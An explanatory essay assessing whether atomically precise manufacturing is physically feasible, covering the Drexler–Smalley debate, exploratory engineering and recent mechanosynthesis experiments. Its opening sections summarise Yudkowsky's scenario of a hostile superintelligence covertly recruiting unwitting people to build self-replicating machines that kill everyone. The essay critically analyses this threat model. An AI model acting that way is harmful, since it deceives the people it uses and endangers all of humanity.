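# Judging claims of rapid technological advance when physical feasibility is disputed

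## What is being claimed, and what is in dispute?

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity depend on technologies that nobody has built. People who make these arguments expect a very capable AI to design new machines or organisms, get them made and use them, faster than anyone could respond. One technology that comes up repeatedly is atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which would make large products by guiding molecules to chosen positions, so that every atom ends up where the designer intended. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Scientists have disputed ever since whether it could work, and forecasters disagree about when anything like it might arrive.

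In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could do with such machines. The AI obtains custom biological molecules through ordinary commerce, with help from people who don't know whom they are helping. The molecules assemble into a crude first factory, and that factory builds what he calls "diamondoid bacteria": tiny devices that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. (To chemists, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. APM advocates use the word more loosely, for any stiff, strongly bonded solid that resembles diamond.)

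Yudkowsky offers the story as a "lower bound" in two senses. He thinks published analysis already shows the minimum that molecular machines could do. He also thinks an AI could do at least as much harm as the one in the story, and might well find a better method. The second claim depends on the first, because if even a superintelligence could not build the machines, this story would not establish a minimum for what it could do, though Yudkowsky would say that other routes remain.

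The same technology appears in his account of how people might prevent the disaster. He argues that someone would have to use a controllable AI for one very large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is an AI whose nanomachines destroy the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and gives it only as a rough measure of the power required. So his estimates of the danger and of what preventing it would take both draw on a view about what molecular machines can do.

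### Five claims in one scenario

Two words need separating first, because writers on this subject often use "feasible" for both. A machine is physically possible if no known law of nature forbids it, whether or not anyone could build it. It is feasible if some sequence of steps, starting from existing tools, would end in someone building it. A scenario like Yudkowsky's then joins five claims:

1. No law of physics forbids the machine.
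2. A workable design exists: some particular arrangement of parts would do the job reliably.
3. A path leads to that design from the tools people have now.
4. AI could travel the path in months or years.
5. The result would be decisive, in that whoever controlled it could overpower everyone else.

Claim 1 is physical possibility, and the first three claims together amount to feasibility. The scenario requires all five to be true, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

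The ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, is a molecular machine that builds other molecules to instructions, so physics allows machines of that general kind. But a ribosome works in water and strings its building blocks together in a line. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review requested by the US Congress, describes the proposed machines as either miniaturised scanning probe microscopes (instruments that image or move single atoms with a very fine tip) or "ribosome-like" systems that would assemble many kinds of block in two or three dimensions. According to the chapter, such systems would also need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects cheaply. The ribosome's existence doesn't show whether a design with all those properties exists.

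Even if machines close to those described in *Nanosystems* are possible, the route to them is disputed. Drexler's mature machines are dry and stiff, but he expects to reach them from soft, wet beginnings. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, a 2015 study by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes his imagined starting point as a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in solution. It would move in steps of about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre), and heat would jostle its parts too much for it to place small molecules accurately. Later machines would gradually do without the liquid. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, agrees that biology is the best place to start. He thinks it is completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, although he says he can't rule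 it out on specific technical grounds. This disputed step comes in the middle of Yudkowsky's scenario, when a factory made from biological molecules has to build something much harder than itself.

Even when the path to a technology is known, following it can take decades. By 2004 researchers had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal, and the National Research Council concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevents lithography (the patterning of surfaces, as in chip-making) at the scale of atoms. It also saw a "vast gulf" between those experiments and a production line. Factories at the time made features 90 nanometres wide. The committee estimated that if the smallest feature kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Eight halvings would bring 90 nanometres down to roughly 0.35, which is a couple of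 atoms across. Even then, industry could only pattern surfaces, which is well short of APM. The trend also doesn't show how long the same progress would take with an AI doing the thinking. That depends on how much of the 40 years is thinking and how much is an experimental bottleneck, meaning work that can go no faster than physical tests allow, however quickly anyone can reason about the results.

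Suppose, finally, that an AI does develop APM quickly. Drexler's figures in *Nanosystems* include production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Forty such doublings would take under five days and multiply the starting stock about a trillion times, if raw materials, energy and cooling kept up. The word "decisive" rests on this arithmetic. But the arithmetic applies to factories, which stay in one place and receive supplies, while Yudkowsky's machines have to survive in the wild. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that organism-like replicators have nothing to do with the factory machinery he proposes. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and takes the dangers of APM very seriously, listed what a free-living replicator would need beyond what a factory needs: it would have to be small and mobile, process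 its own feedstock, carry its own computer and harvest its own materials. Jones raised a different worry in 2008, that rigid nanomachines might work only in a vacuum at low temperature, in which case he would expect them to have almost no impact. None of this shows that a nanofactory would be harmless. Phoenix thinks a country with a large enough lead could multiply its weapons fast enough to gain a decisive advantage without any free-living replicators. But an AI could achieve everything in claims 1 to 4 and still not have the machines Yudkowsky describes.

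### Who disagrees, and what they count as evidence

APM has few advocates, and Drexler has done a large share of the work himself. He calls his method exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to analyse machines that nobody can yet build. He offers calculations with generous safety margins as evidence. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a copy of the Open Philanthropy study that quotes its interviews at length, gives an example. A conveyor inside a nanofactory carries molecular parts at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre apart, so 100 million parts pass a given point each second, allowing up to 100 million reactions. Even if that rate is cut by a factor of 100 to be safe, each device performs a million operations a second. At that rate, Drexler says, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in around 1,000 seconds,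 given enough energy and cooling. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it assumes that mechanosynthesis, the forming or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the molecules, works reliably in every device, and a skeptic will want to see that in a laboratory.

Experimental scientists mostly ask for just that. Jones has written that theoretical proposals which conflict with what nanoscience has learned aren't worth pursuing. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probe microscopes, is a skeptic too, but a more particular one than people often assume. In a 2011 interview he gave Drexler credit for the central idea, and called chemistry on single atoms driven by mechanical force "demonstrably valid". His objection is to the leap from a few carefully chosen materials to a technology that makes practically anything. (Drexler, for his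 part, says that APM never included a universal assembler. Many of the hostile remarks about his work, including some from the chemist Richard Smalley in a well-known published exchange, took aim at that stronger idea.)

Official reviews have reached different conclusions. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Two years later, the National Research Council's committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them because so few of the underlying concepts had been demonstrated experimentally. It thought nobody could yet predict the error rates, speeds or efficiencies that such systems would eventually reach. The British report deserves less weight than its authorship suggests. Open Philanthropy points out that only two pages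 of it discuss the subject, and that they seem to address the older picture of tiny mobile assemblers building things atom by atom, which Drexler regards as less certain than APM.

Everyone agrees that the experiments are missing, but the two camps disagree about why. Drexler's explanation is that nobody is running a focused programme, because there is no agreement about whether APM is feasible or which path to follow. The US government's nanotechnology initiative had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, but "nanotechnology" there covers almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres, and there was no focused effort on APM. Jones answers that a huge amount of ordinary nanoscience bears directly on Drexler's proposals, and that progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. The absence of results is modest evidence against feasibility if Jones is right,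 but little evidence either way if Drexler is.

The picture had not changed much by 2024. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still describes the field as in its early stages, with a literature often dominated by older, speculative papers. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic and does experiments of his own, finds in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* that the book's mathematics holds up well enough to be interesting, though the machines may be slower and weaker than Drexler suggested. He also finds that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments. Advocates keep working on designs. According to the blog post *Drexler’s Nanotech Software* (2024), Drexler launched an open-source program that autumn to help people produce better ones, and now prefers the name "generative nanotechnology".

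AI-risk writers also cite the record of AI itself, which neither camp of nanotechnologists uses much as evidence. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. These cases bear on claim 4 because they show AI doing certain kinds of thinking very quickly, but they have no direct bearing on whether a nanofactory would work. Not every argument from this group depends on an AI escaping control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, though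 his argument still depends on which dangerous technologies can be made.

Lastly, forecasters and funders tend to treat other people's judgement as data. Open Philanthropy said it had not examined the technical arguments carefully. It interviewed five people (Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Phoenix and the MIT scientist Adam Marblestone), read the official reviews and reported where they agreed. Most of the five found some form of APM plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how much of Drexler's vision would prove achievable, and how soon. The sample is small, the study gives most of its space to Drexler's perspective, and Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler. The study is still useful because Open Philanthropy put the same questions to people who rarely address each other.

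### Inside and outside views

Much of this comes from a disagreement about how to forecast in general. A couple planning a new kitchen might list the jobs, estimate the time for each, and get a total of six weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast reasoned from the details of the case. Their neighbour might instead ask how long the last five kitchens on the street took, and learn that each took at least ten weeks. This is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The five kitchens are its reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster has chosen. The outside view includes delays that no one thinks to list, but it can mislead if, for example, those five kitchens were all in older houses with bad wiring.

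Choosing a reference class is fairly easy for kitchens, but for APM it is most of the problem. In a passage that GiveWell reprints, the National Research Council's committee gave two examples of earlier work resembling Drexler's: Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of exploring space with rockets, and modern studies of "space elevators", cables reaching up into orbit that rely on still hypothetical carbon nanotube materials. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published, but nobody has built a space elevator.

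## What can an argument from the laws of physics prove?

Drexler believes he has done for molecular machines what Tsiolkovsky did for rockets. His method, exploratory engineering, can refute some objections to atomically precise manufacturing (APM). It is much less informative about how or when anyone would build the first machine.

Drexler's two early books apply the method with different standards of proof. In *Engines of Creation*, written for the general public, he promised machines called assemblers that could build anything with absolute precision, something approaching immortality, and colonies across the solar system, according to Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. *Nanosystems* grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing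 with applications to computation* (1991), which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler explains that he tried in *Engines* to estimate where the boundary of the possible lies, using a less conservative standard of proof, and in *Nanosystems* made a more careful case for fewer materials and products. Being persuaded by *Nanosystems* is therefore no particular reason to believe everything in *Engines*, and a mistake in *Engines* may not affect the argument in *Nanosystems*.

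### How exploratory engineering works

An appendix to *Nanosystems* sets out the method under another name, "theoretical applied science". Chris Phoenix, writing for Nanotechnology Now, describes it as a bridge between science and engineering. Scientists develop and test theories, and engineers apply the most reliable ones to get predictable results. Drexler applies those reliable theories to machines that engineers can't yet make.

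He uses only physics that nobody seriously doubts, picks designs simple enough to analyse even if better ones probably exist, and leaves wide safety margins. An ordinary engineer who makes every part ten times stronger than necessary will lose business to a competitor, but someone analysing a machine that nobody can build has no competitors and can accept the waste. If the analysis is right, it gives a lower bound on performance, so real machines of this kind should perform at least this well. Yudkowsky relies on this when he calls his scenario a lower bound.

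The appendix also argues that having several options can make a designer more confident, because only one has to work. Suppose there are five candidate reactions for attaching a carbon atom, each with an even chance of working. If those chances are independent, all five will fail only one time in 32. A scientist with five rival explanations, by contrast, still doesn't know which is true.

That reasoning is sound for a single part, but a nanofactory needs many kinds of part, and all of them have to work. If it needs 20 kinds, each with the same 31-in-32 chance, the chance that all of them work is about 53%. The reactions also may not fail independently. If carbon surfaces rearrange in a way the designer didn't expect, all five reactions could fail together.

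### How much does a molecular arm shake?

One of the earliest objections to Drexler's machines was that heat makes every molecule vibrate. In Garfinkel (1990), *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the MIT chemist Robert Silby objects that Drexler treats molecules as mechanical parts when real molecules bend and vibrate. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler responds by calculating how far thermal vibration would move the tip of a robot arm out of position.

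Treat the arm as a spring. Pushing its tip a distance x out of place stores an energy of ½k<sub>s</sub>x², where k<sub>s</sub> is the arm's stiffness. At temperature T, heat gives a spring an average energy of ½kT in each direction of movement, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical error σ:

σ² = kT / k<sub>s</sub>

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.020 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. If the tip must stay within 0.1 nanometres of its target, which is about the precision Drexler claims for these machines, it will miss about once in every 1.1 million attempts, counting only one direction of movement. A device performing a million operations a second would make roughly one mistake per second, which is far too many. But doubling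 the stiffness to 20 newtons per metre reduces σ to 0.014 nanometres, and the error rate falls to about one in 270 billion, or one mistake every three days. Drexler can allow wide margins here because modest increases in stiffness reduce errors so much.

An arm that stiff doesn't have to be very large. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 nanometres thick, held at one end, has a stiffness of about 25 newtons per metre. It would contain a little over five million atoms; Rintamaki gives four million for the arm in *Nanosystems*. If the same rod were made of protein, which is perhaps 200 times less stiff than diamond, its tip would wander by about 0.18 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares building with such an arm to repairing a wristwatch while suffering from Parkinson's disease. This flexibility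 is also why Drexler doesn't expect his first, biomolecular machines to place small molecules accurately.

Quantum uncertainty is a smaller problem. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* considers a carbon atom held by a single bond with a stiffness of 440 newtons per metre. Those figures imply a spread in the atom's position of only about 0.004 nanometres.

So the claim that heat must make any molecular robot arm unworkable is wrong, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the calculation assumes that the diamond arm has already been built. It also doesn't show whether the molecule held at the tip would react as intended once it was in place.

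### What the method leaves out

The last chapter of *Nanosystems* discusses how to get to a nanofactory. Drexler reasons backward, asking what simpler machine could build the finished factory, then what could build that machine, and so on until he reaches something a laboratory might make. The resulting sequence starts with soft machines in liquid and ends with dry factories making large objects.

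The chapter outlines a strategy, and most of its steps have been analysed far less than the arm. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he hadn't written extensively about the move away from liquids. He suggested making it gradually, starting with a machine that controls where a molecule goes while random motion still turns it to the right angle. He also observed that soft systems are difficult to design but relatively easy to make, whereas hard systems are easy to design but nobody can make them yet. Exploratory engineers choose designs that are easy to analyse, and in this field those are the designs we are furthest from being able to build. A thorough analysis of a diamond gearbox is therefore no sign that anyone is close to building one.

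The method also doesn't yield dates. The economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and expects little in it to be badly wrong. But in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that Drexler's conclusions about the limits of manufacturing would hold equally well if technology kept improving at today's rate for a few more centuries or if progress slowed tenfold and continued for millennia. He guessed that the world had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in the 27 years since *Engines*, with no sign of acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. His guess is about human researchers, so it can't settle what an AI could do, but it shows how little the physics limits the timetable. Some defenders of the method agree. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay defending it, treats hopes for assemblers in the near term as false optimism that distracts from the real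 value of Drexler's work.

### Drexler and Smalley

The most famous attack on Drexler's chemistry came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could never work, for two reasons. He thought a machine would have to hold every atom around the reaction site to control a reaction. That would take many manipulators, and they wouldn't all fit because they are themselves made of atoms ("fat fingers"). The atoms would also bond to the manipulators, so the machine often couldn't let them go ("sticky fingers").

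Garfinkel had raised a similar objection in 1990, arguing that a lone atom would stick to a robot arm and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally add small reactive groups of atoms rather than single atoms, but he admitted that he had sometimes used language that suggested literal atom-by-atom construction.

In 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter accusing him of attacking a straw man. Drexler said his machines would guide reactive molecules into position and, like enzymes and ribosomes, would neither have nor need the fingers Smalley had objected to. The accusation was largely right as far as Drexler's technical work was concerned. *Molecular engineering* had described positioning "reactive groups" as early as 1981. But his popular writing had helped create the misunderstanding.

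In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter and the three that followed, with an introduction by Baum. Smalley welcomed what he took to be a concession about single atoms, then extended his argument to larger building blocks, reasoning that each block contains several atoms and so would take even more fingers to control. This was the weakest point in his case, because atoms inside a molecule are already bonded to each other, as Drexler replied, and chemists routinely carry out precise reactions without holding each atom separately.

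Smalley then took the comparison with enzymes literally and asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect and replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. If Drexler had a different liquid in mind, or none at all, Smalley wanted him to describe this new chemistry, which he said had "eluded us for centuries".

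Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site would serve in place of a solvent. Holding the molecules at the right angle would let them collide more than a trillion times a second until they reacted. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

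Drexler and Smalley were mostly talking past each other. Drexler had mentioned enzymes as proof that precise chemistry doesn't require fingers, while Smalley treated them as a proposed component. Smalley was also wrong to say that enzymes can only work in water. In the 1980s, Alexander Klibanov and other chemists had shown that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents with almost no water. Industry was also already growing diamond films from hot gas, without water or enzymes. But neither example shows that Drexler's proposal would work, because neither process puts a chosen molecule at a chosen site and then moves on to the next one.

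Drexler and Smalley did finally address the same question, which was what happens when a reaction gives the wrong product. Drexler wrote that the designer must then change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the combinations that reliably work would amount to more than "a very, very short list". To react as intended, two molecules have to pass through a particular sequence of shapes, which involves many atoms moving at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but he expected it to be the wrong one most of the time.

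Drexler claimed near-perfect reliability for "suitably chosen reactants", and Smalley was asking how many of those exist. The general laws of physics don't give the number, so researchers have to work through reactions one at a time, by calculation and then by experiment. It is also unclear how many reactions a factory would need, and neither man offered a figure. A factory that made only diamond parts might get by with a few dozen, while one that made nearly everything would need far more.

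Both men also overreached. Smalley closed by saying that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed he implicitly agreed the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow. He also accused Drexler of scaring children. Drexler compared his studies to the chain-reaction calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project, but physicists made the calculations that led to the bomb after experimenters had discovered nuclear fission. About a year after the exchange, Philip Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the mechanosynthetic steps outlined in *Nanosystems*.

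The National Research Council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, largely left this last question open rather than adopting either man's conclusion. Its committee found that nobody could reliably predict the range of achievable reactions or the best research path. It didn't declare the machines impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could connect the theoretical models to experimental demonstrations.

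### Heat, water and surfaces

Richard Jones's criticism is stronger than Smalley's because he claims less. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he says *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and its proposals don't obviously break physical laws. He objects that research has overtaken some of Drexler's estimates and that many vital components are still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design. He also thinks advocates seriously underestimate the strong surface forces and Brownian motion (random jostling caused by heat) found at the nanoscale.

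Surface forces have almost no effect on familiar machines. A car's weight, for example, is far greater than the attraction between its parts. But a part ten nanometres across has negligible weight, and two flat surfaces a third of a nanometre apart in a vacuum attract each other with a pressure of a thousand atmospheres or more, so parts that touch may stick. Drexler's partial answer is that a strong pull between two surfaces doesn't stop them sliding if it stays nearly constant as they slide, and a chapter of *Nanosystems* analyses bearings with that property.

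A newly made surface may also differ from the one in the design, because its atoms have unused bonds and often shift position to pair up with their neighbours. In the comments under Jones's post, Moriarty says Drexler chose his material well, because diamond coated with hydrogen is one of the few surfaces that avoid this. He expects problems of this kind in every other system that anyone proposes. If he's right, advocates can't assume that success with diamond would carry over to other materials.

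The stiffness calculation is a good answer to Jones's worry about heat, as long as the parts really are stiff. That worry is also mainly about devices in ordinary surroundings, and less about machines in a very cold, near-perfect vacuum. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's concerns about positional error, mechanosynthesis and error correction. That seems too generous on mechanosynthesis, given what the National Research Council was unable to predict.

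The possible machines also differ in whether they must work in water. A sealed factory can keep water out, but a device in the body or outdoors would have water molecules striking it from every side and other molecules settling on its surfaces. Drexler's early machines would also have to work in liquid. Jones argues in his book *Soft Machines* that cells exploit these conditions, using random motion to bring parts together and surface forces to assemble them. His objections are therefore much more damaging to free-roaming "diamondoid bacteria" than to a sealed factory.

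Even so, Jones doesn't say that the factory is impossible. In a comment on his own post, he writes that a scientist can say at most that it will be very much harder to build than some of its advocates claim. He adds that an engineer should compare its benefits with those of whatever other technologies will exist by the time it's ready, several decades later, and he doubts that it would pass that test.

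### "Nature already does it" and "it is impossible"

Advocates often begin with biology. *Nanomedicine* quotes the Nobel chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, who says natural processes reassure chemists by proving that highly complex systems can be built from molecular components. Jones accepts this much. But, as with the ribosome, an existing system proves only that the properties it has are possible. If a proposed system differs from it, each difference needs a separate argument.

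In essays published shortly before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that birds don't prove people can fly, because a flying machine would have to lift a person as well as itself. He was right about that, but in 1901 he also made the much stronger claim that an aircraft able to carry even one man from place to place at will would require the discovery of some new metal or some new force.

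Newcomb reasoned that weight increases faster than wing area. A flying machine made ten times as long, wide and high weighs 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must hold up ten times the weight. The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying a little over three times as fast. That requires a light, powerful engine. The Wrights built one of about 12 horsepower with a crankcase made of aluminium, which was already a known metal. Newcomb's physics was correct, but he made a mistaken, unstated assumption about what engineers would be able to do with it.

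The case of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is less clear-cut. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. The previous year John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei with fast protons. Each split released far more energy than a proton carried, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target at the energies they used, so the process as a whole used far more energy than it released.

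That verdict on proton beams was correct, but Rutherford tacitly assumed that an experimenter must supply the energy for every reaction separately. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon saw that if a neutron set off a reaction that released two more neutrons, the process would continue by itself. Nobody then knew of such a reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in uranium in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. The laws Rutherford relied on still hold, but he had made an engineering assumption, and physics also lacked a fact that nobody could have supplied in 1933.

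Newcomb and Rutherford are famous because they were wrong, so their cases can't show how often scientists err when they call something impossible. Smalley himself said in October 2000 that such scientists are usually wrong, and Freitas and Merkle print that remark beside his statement, 11 months later, that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". But the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines in 1775, and no one has built a working one since.

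These verdicts differ in how much they rule out. The laws of thermodynamics forbid every perpetual-motion machine, including designs that nobody has thought of. Newcomb and Rutherford ruled out the methods they had considered and then generalised. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay whose writer disclaims any expertise in physics, fairly points out that the space of possible nanomachines is huge, so a proof that none of them can work would have to be extremely robust. Smalley never offered such a proof. He had no law that forbids mechanosynthesis, only a well-informed doubt about how many reactions would work. That puts his verdict in the same class as Newcomb's, but the flaw in it doesn't mean the machines will work, because a large space of designs may contain a good one that nobody ever finds.

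The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, set out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), would take the argument further. It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is true, showing that APM is physically possible would do much to show that its main capabilities will arrive someday. Bostrom acknowledges two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with physics but too difficult to build however long people try, or people might never develop it even though they could. One commenter on the online essay illustrates the second possibility with city-sized cheesecakes, which are presumably feasible but which nobody will bake. The conjecture also has no time limit, so it could be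 true even if a technology took ten thousand years to arrive.

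## What have laboratories managed to build atom by atom?

Experimenters could already move single atoms when Drexler published *Nanosystems*. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, working at IBM, spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current drops about tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre of distance, so scanning the tip across the surface and measuring the current produces a height map fine enough to show single atoms. The tip can also drag an atom sideways.

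Xenon barely sticks to nickel, though, and Eigler and Schweizer neither made nor broke a strong chemical bond. A team in Japan came closer to mechanosynthesis in 2003, when it used mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put silicon atoms back. APM would require going much further, by repeatedly adding new material at chosen sites and building upwards from the surface.

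### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle informally began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000. They hoped to build a desktop machine that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into diamondoid products. According to the Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, they would have to learn to form bonds on diamond by mechanical force, assemble parts under computer control, and run millions of assembly lines at once. They planned to finish all three stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

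The schedule assumed ideal funding, which Freitas and Merkle put at $1 million to $5 million a year over five years. But the participants mostly donated their time and equipment, worth about $200,000 a year until 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. So the missed deadlines are weak evidence about the chemistry. They are better evidence that the planners were too optimistic, since even the ideal budget was tiny for a project meant to transform manufacturing.

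The Collaboration mostly produced calculations. In 2007 its members finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine molecular tools that, in theory, were enough to make diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. The study gives a rough estimate of how many reactions a diamond-making factory would need, a question Drexler and Smalley had left open.

A basic step in this work was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip anything at that scale, so it has to be bonded to the pair, press it against the surface until a new bond forms there, and then break its own bond as it withdraws. In an early simulation of a tool built around germanium, the pair stayed attached to the tool in four runs out of five. A similar tool built around silicon failed every time. Members of the Collaboration later ran a more elaborate simulation in which the germanium tool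 always succeeded, a large enough difference that the tool needs to be tested by experiment.

Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who had criticised the whole programme, led the only experimental group that took part. In 2004 he had asked how anyone would find one molecular tool with another to line them up. He began work on diamond in 2008 with money from a British research council, and after ten months his group had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface.

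The obstacles were practical. An experimenter who damages the tip while working on silicon can often repair it by pushing it gently into the sample, which leaves silicon atoms on the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so Moriarty's group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas a silicon wafer needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C. The group never placed carbon on diamond, but it did much better after switching to silicon, where it made a tiny switch that the tip could operate by force alone.

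In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed this history and consulted Moriarty. Titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was close to dead, though a new technique might revive it. He guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone ever built one. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that routinely picking up an atom and putting it down was far harder than sliding it along a surface.

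The field was more active than it looked. CBN Nano Technologies, an offshoot of the Canadian Bank Note Company, had been working on the problem in Ottawa with Freitas and Merkle, but its main results began to appear only in 2025. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* dates the effort to about 2009 and says the company originally wanted security features that forgers couldn't copy. The same article says the Canadian government agreed in about 2019 to contribute $40 million.

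### Turning the microscope around

An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope (STM) tip is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its end, and they can change during an experiment. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface.

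Researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heat it to 1,200°C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across at the top. This blunt chip replaces the sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. On the surface facing it, they scatter tall, rigid molecules, each sharp enough to act as a tip. As the chip moves over a molecule, the current between them produces an image of the atoms on the chip. Structures are also built on the chip, so the operator can inspect the same spot with several molecules in turn.

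The molecule's body is a modified version of adamantane, the smallest diamondoid, with one germanium atom in its carbon cage. Three legs bond it to the silicon underneath. A pair of carbon atoms on top holds an iodine atom as a protective cap. Once the operator removes the iodine, the exposed carbon bonds very readily to whatever it touches.

This arrangement resolves the question Moriarty raised in 2004. The molecule that will carry out the reaction also provides the image showing its own position, so the operator can line it up with a particular atom on the chip.

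For a first test, Barrera and colleagues coated the chip with hydrogen and tried to remove single hydrogen atoms from it. They set the voltage to zero, brought an uncapped molecule towards the chosen atom, and withdrew it. The hydrogen came away in 27 of 28 trials. The team worked at 4.4 kelvin, or about −269°C, in an ultra-high vacuum. By their calculation, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer while the molecule and chip are well apart, and it vanishes as they come together. The typical thermal energy at 4.4 kelvin is about 3,000 times smaller than that barrier, so heat couldn't have driven the reaction, which happened because the team moved the molecule and chip together.

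### Placing carbon

Removing atoms is only half of construction. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, a preprint from the same company dated May 2026, used the same molecule to add them. One transfer goes like this:

1. The operator chooses a spot on the hydrogen-coated chip and uses voltage pulses to remove two neighbouring hydrogen atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms that each have a bond to spare.
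2. Away from that spot, the operator raises the voltage until the molecule loses its iodine cap.
3. The operator lines the molecule up midway between the two silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero.
4. The chip and the molecule come together and separate again. The operator takes a picture and repeats the approach, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, until the picture changes.
5. At the right depth, a carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the two sides separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair settles into a bridge between the two silicon atoms.
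6. The operator moves to a fresh molecule and uses it to check the result.

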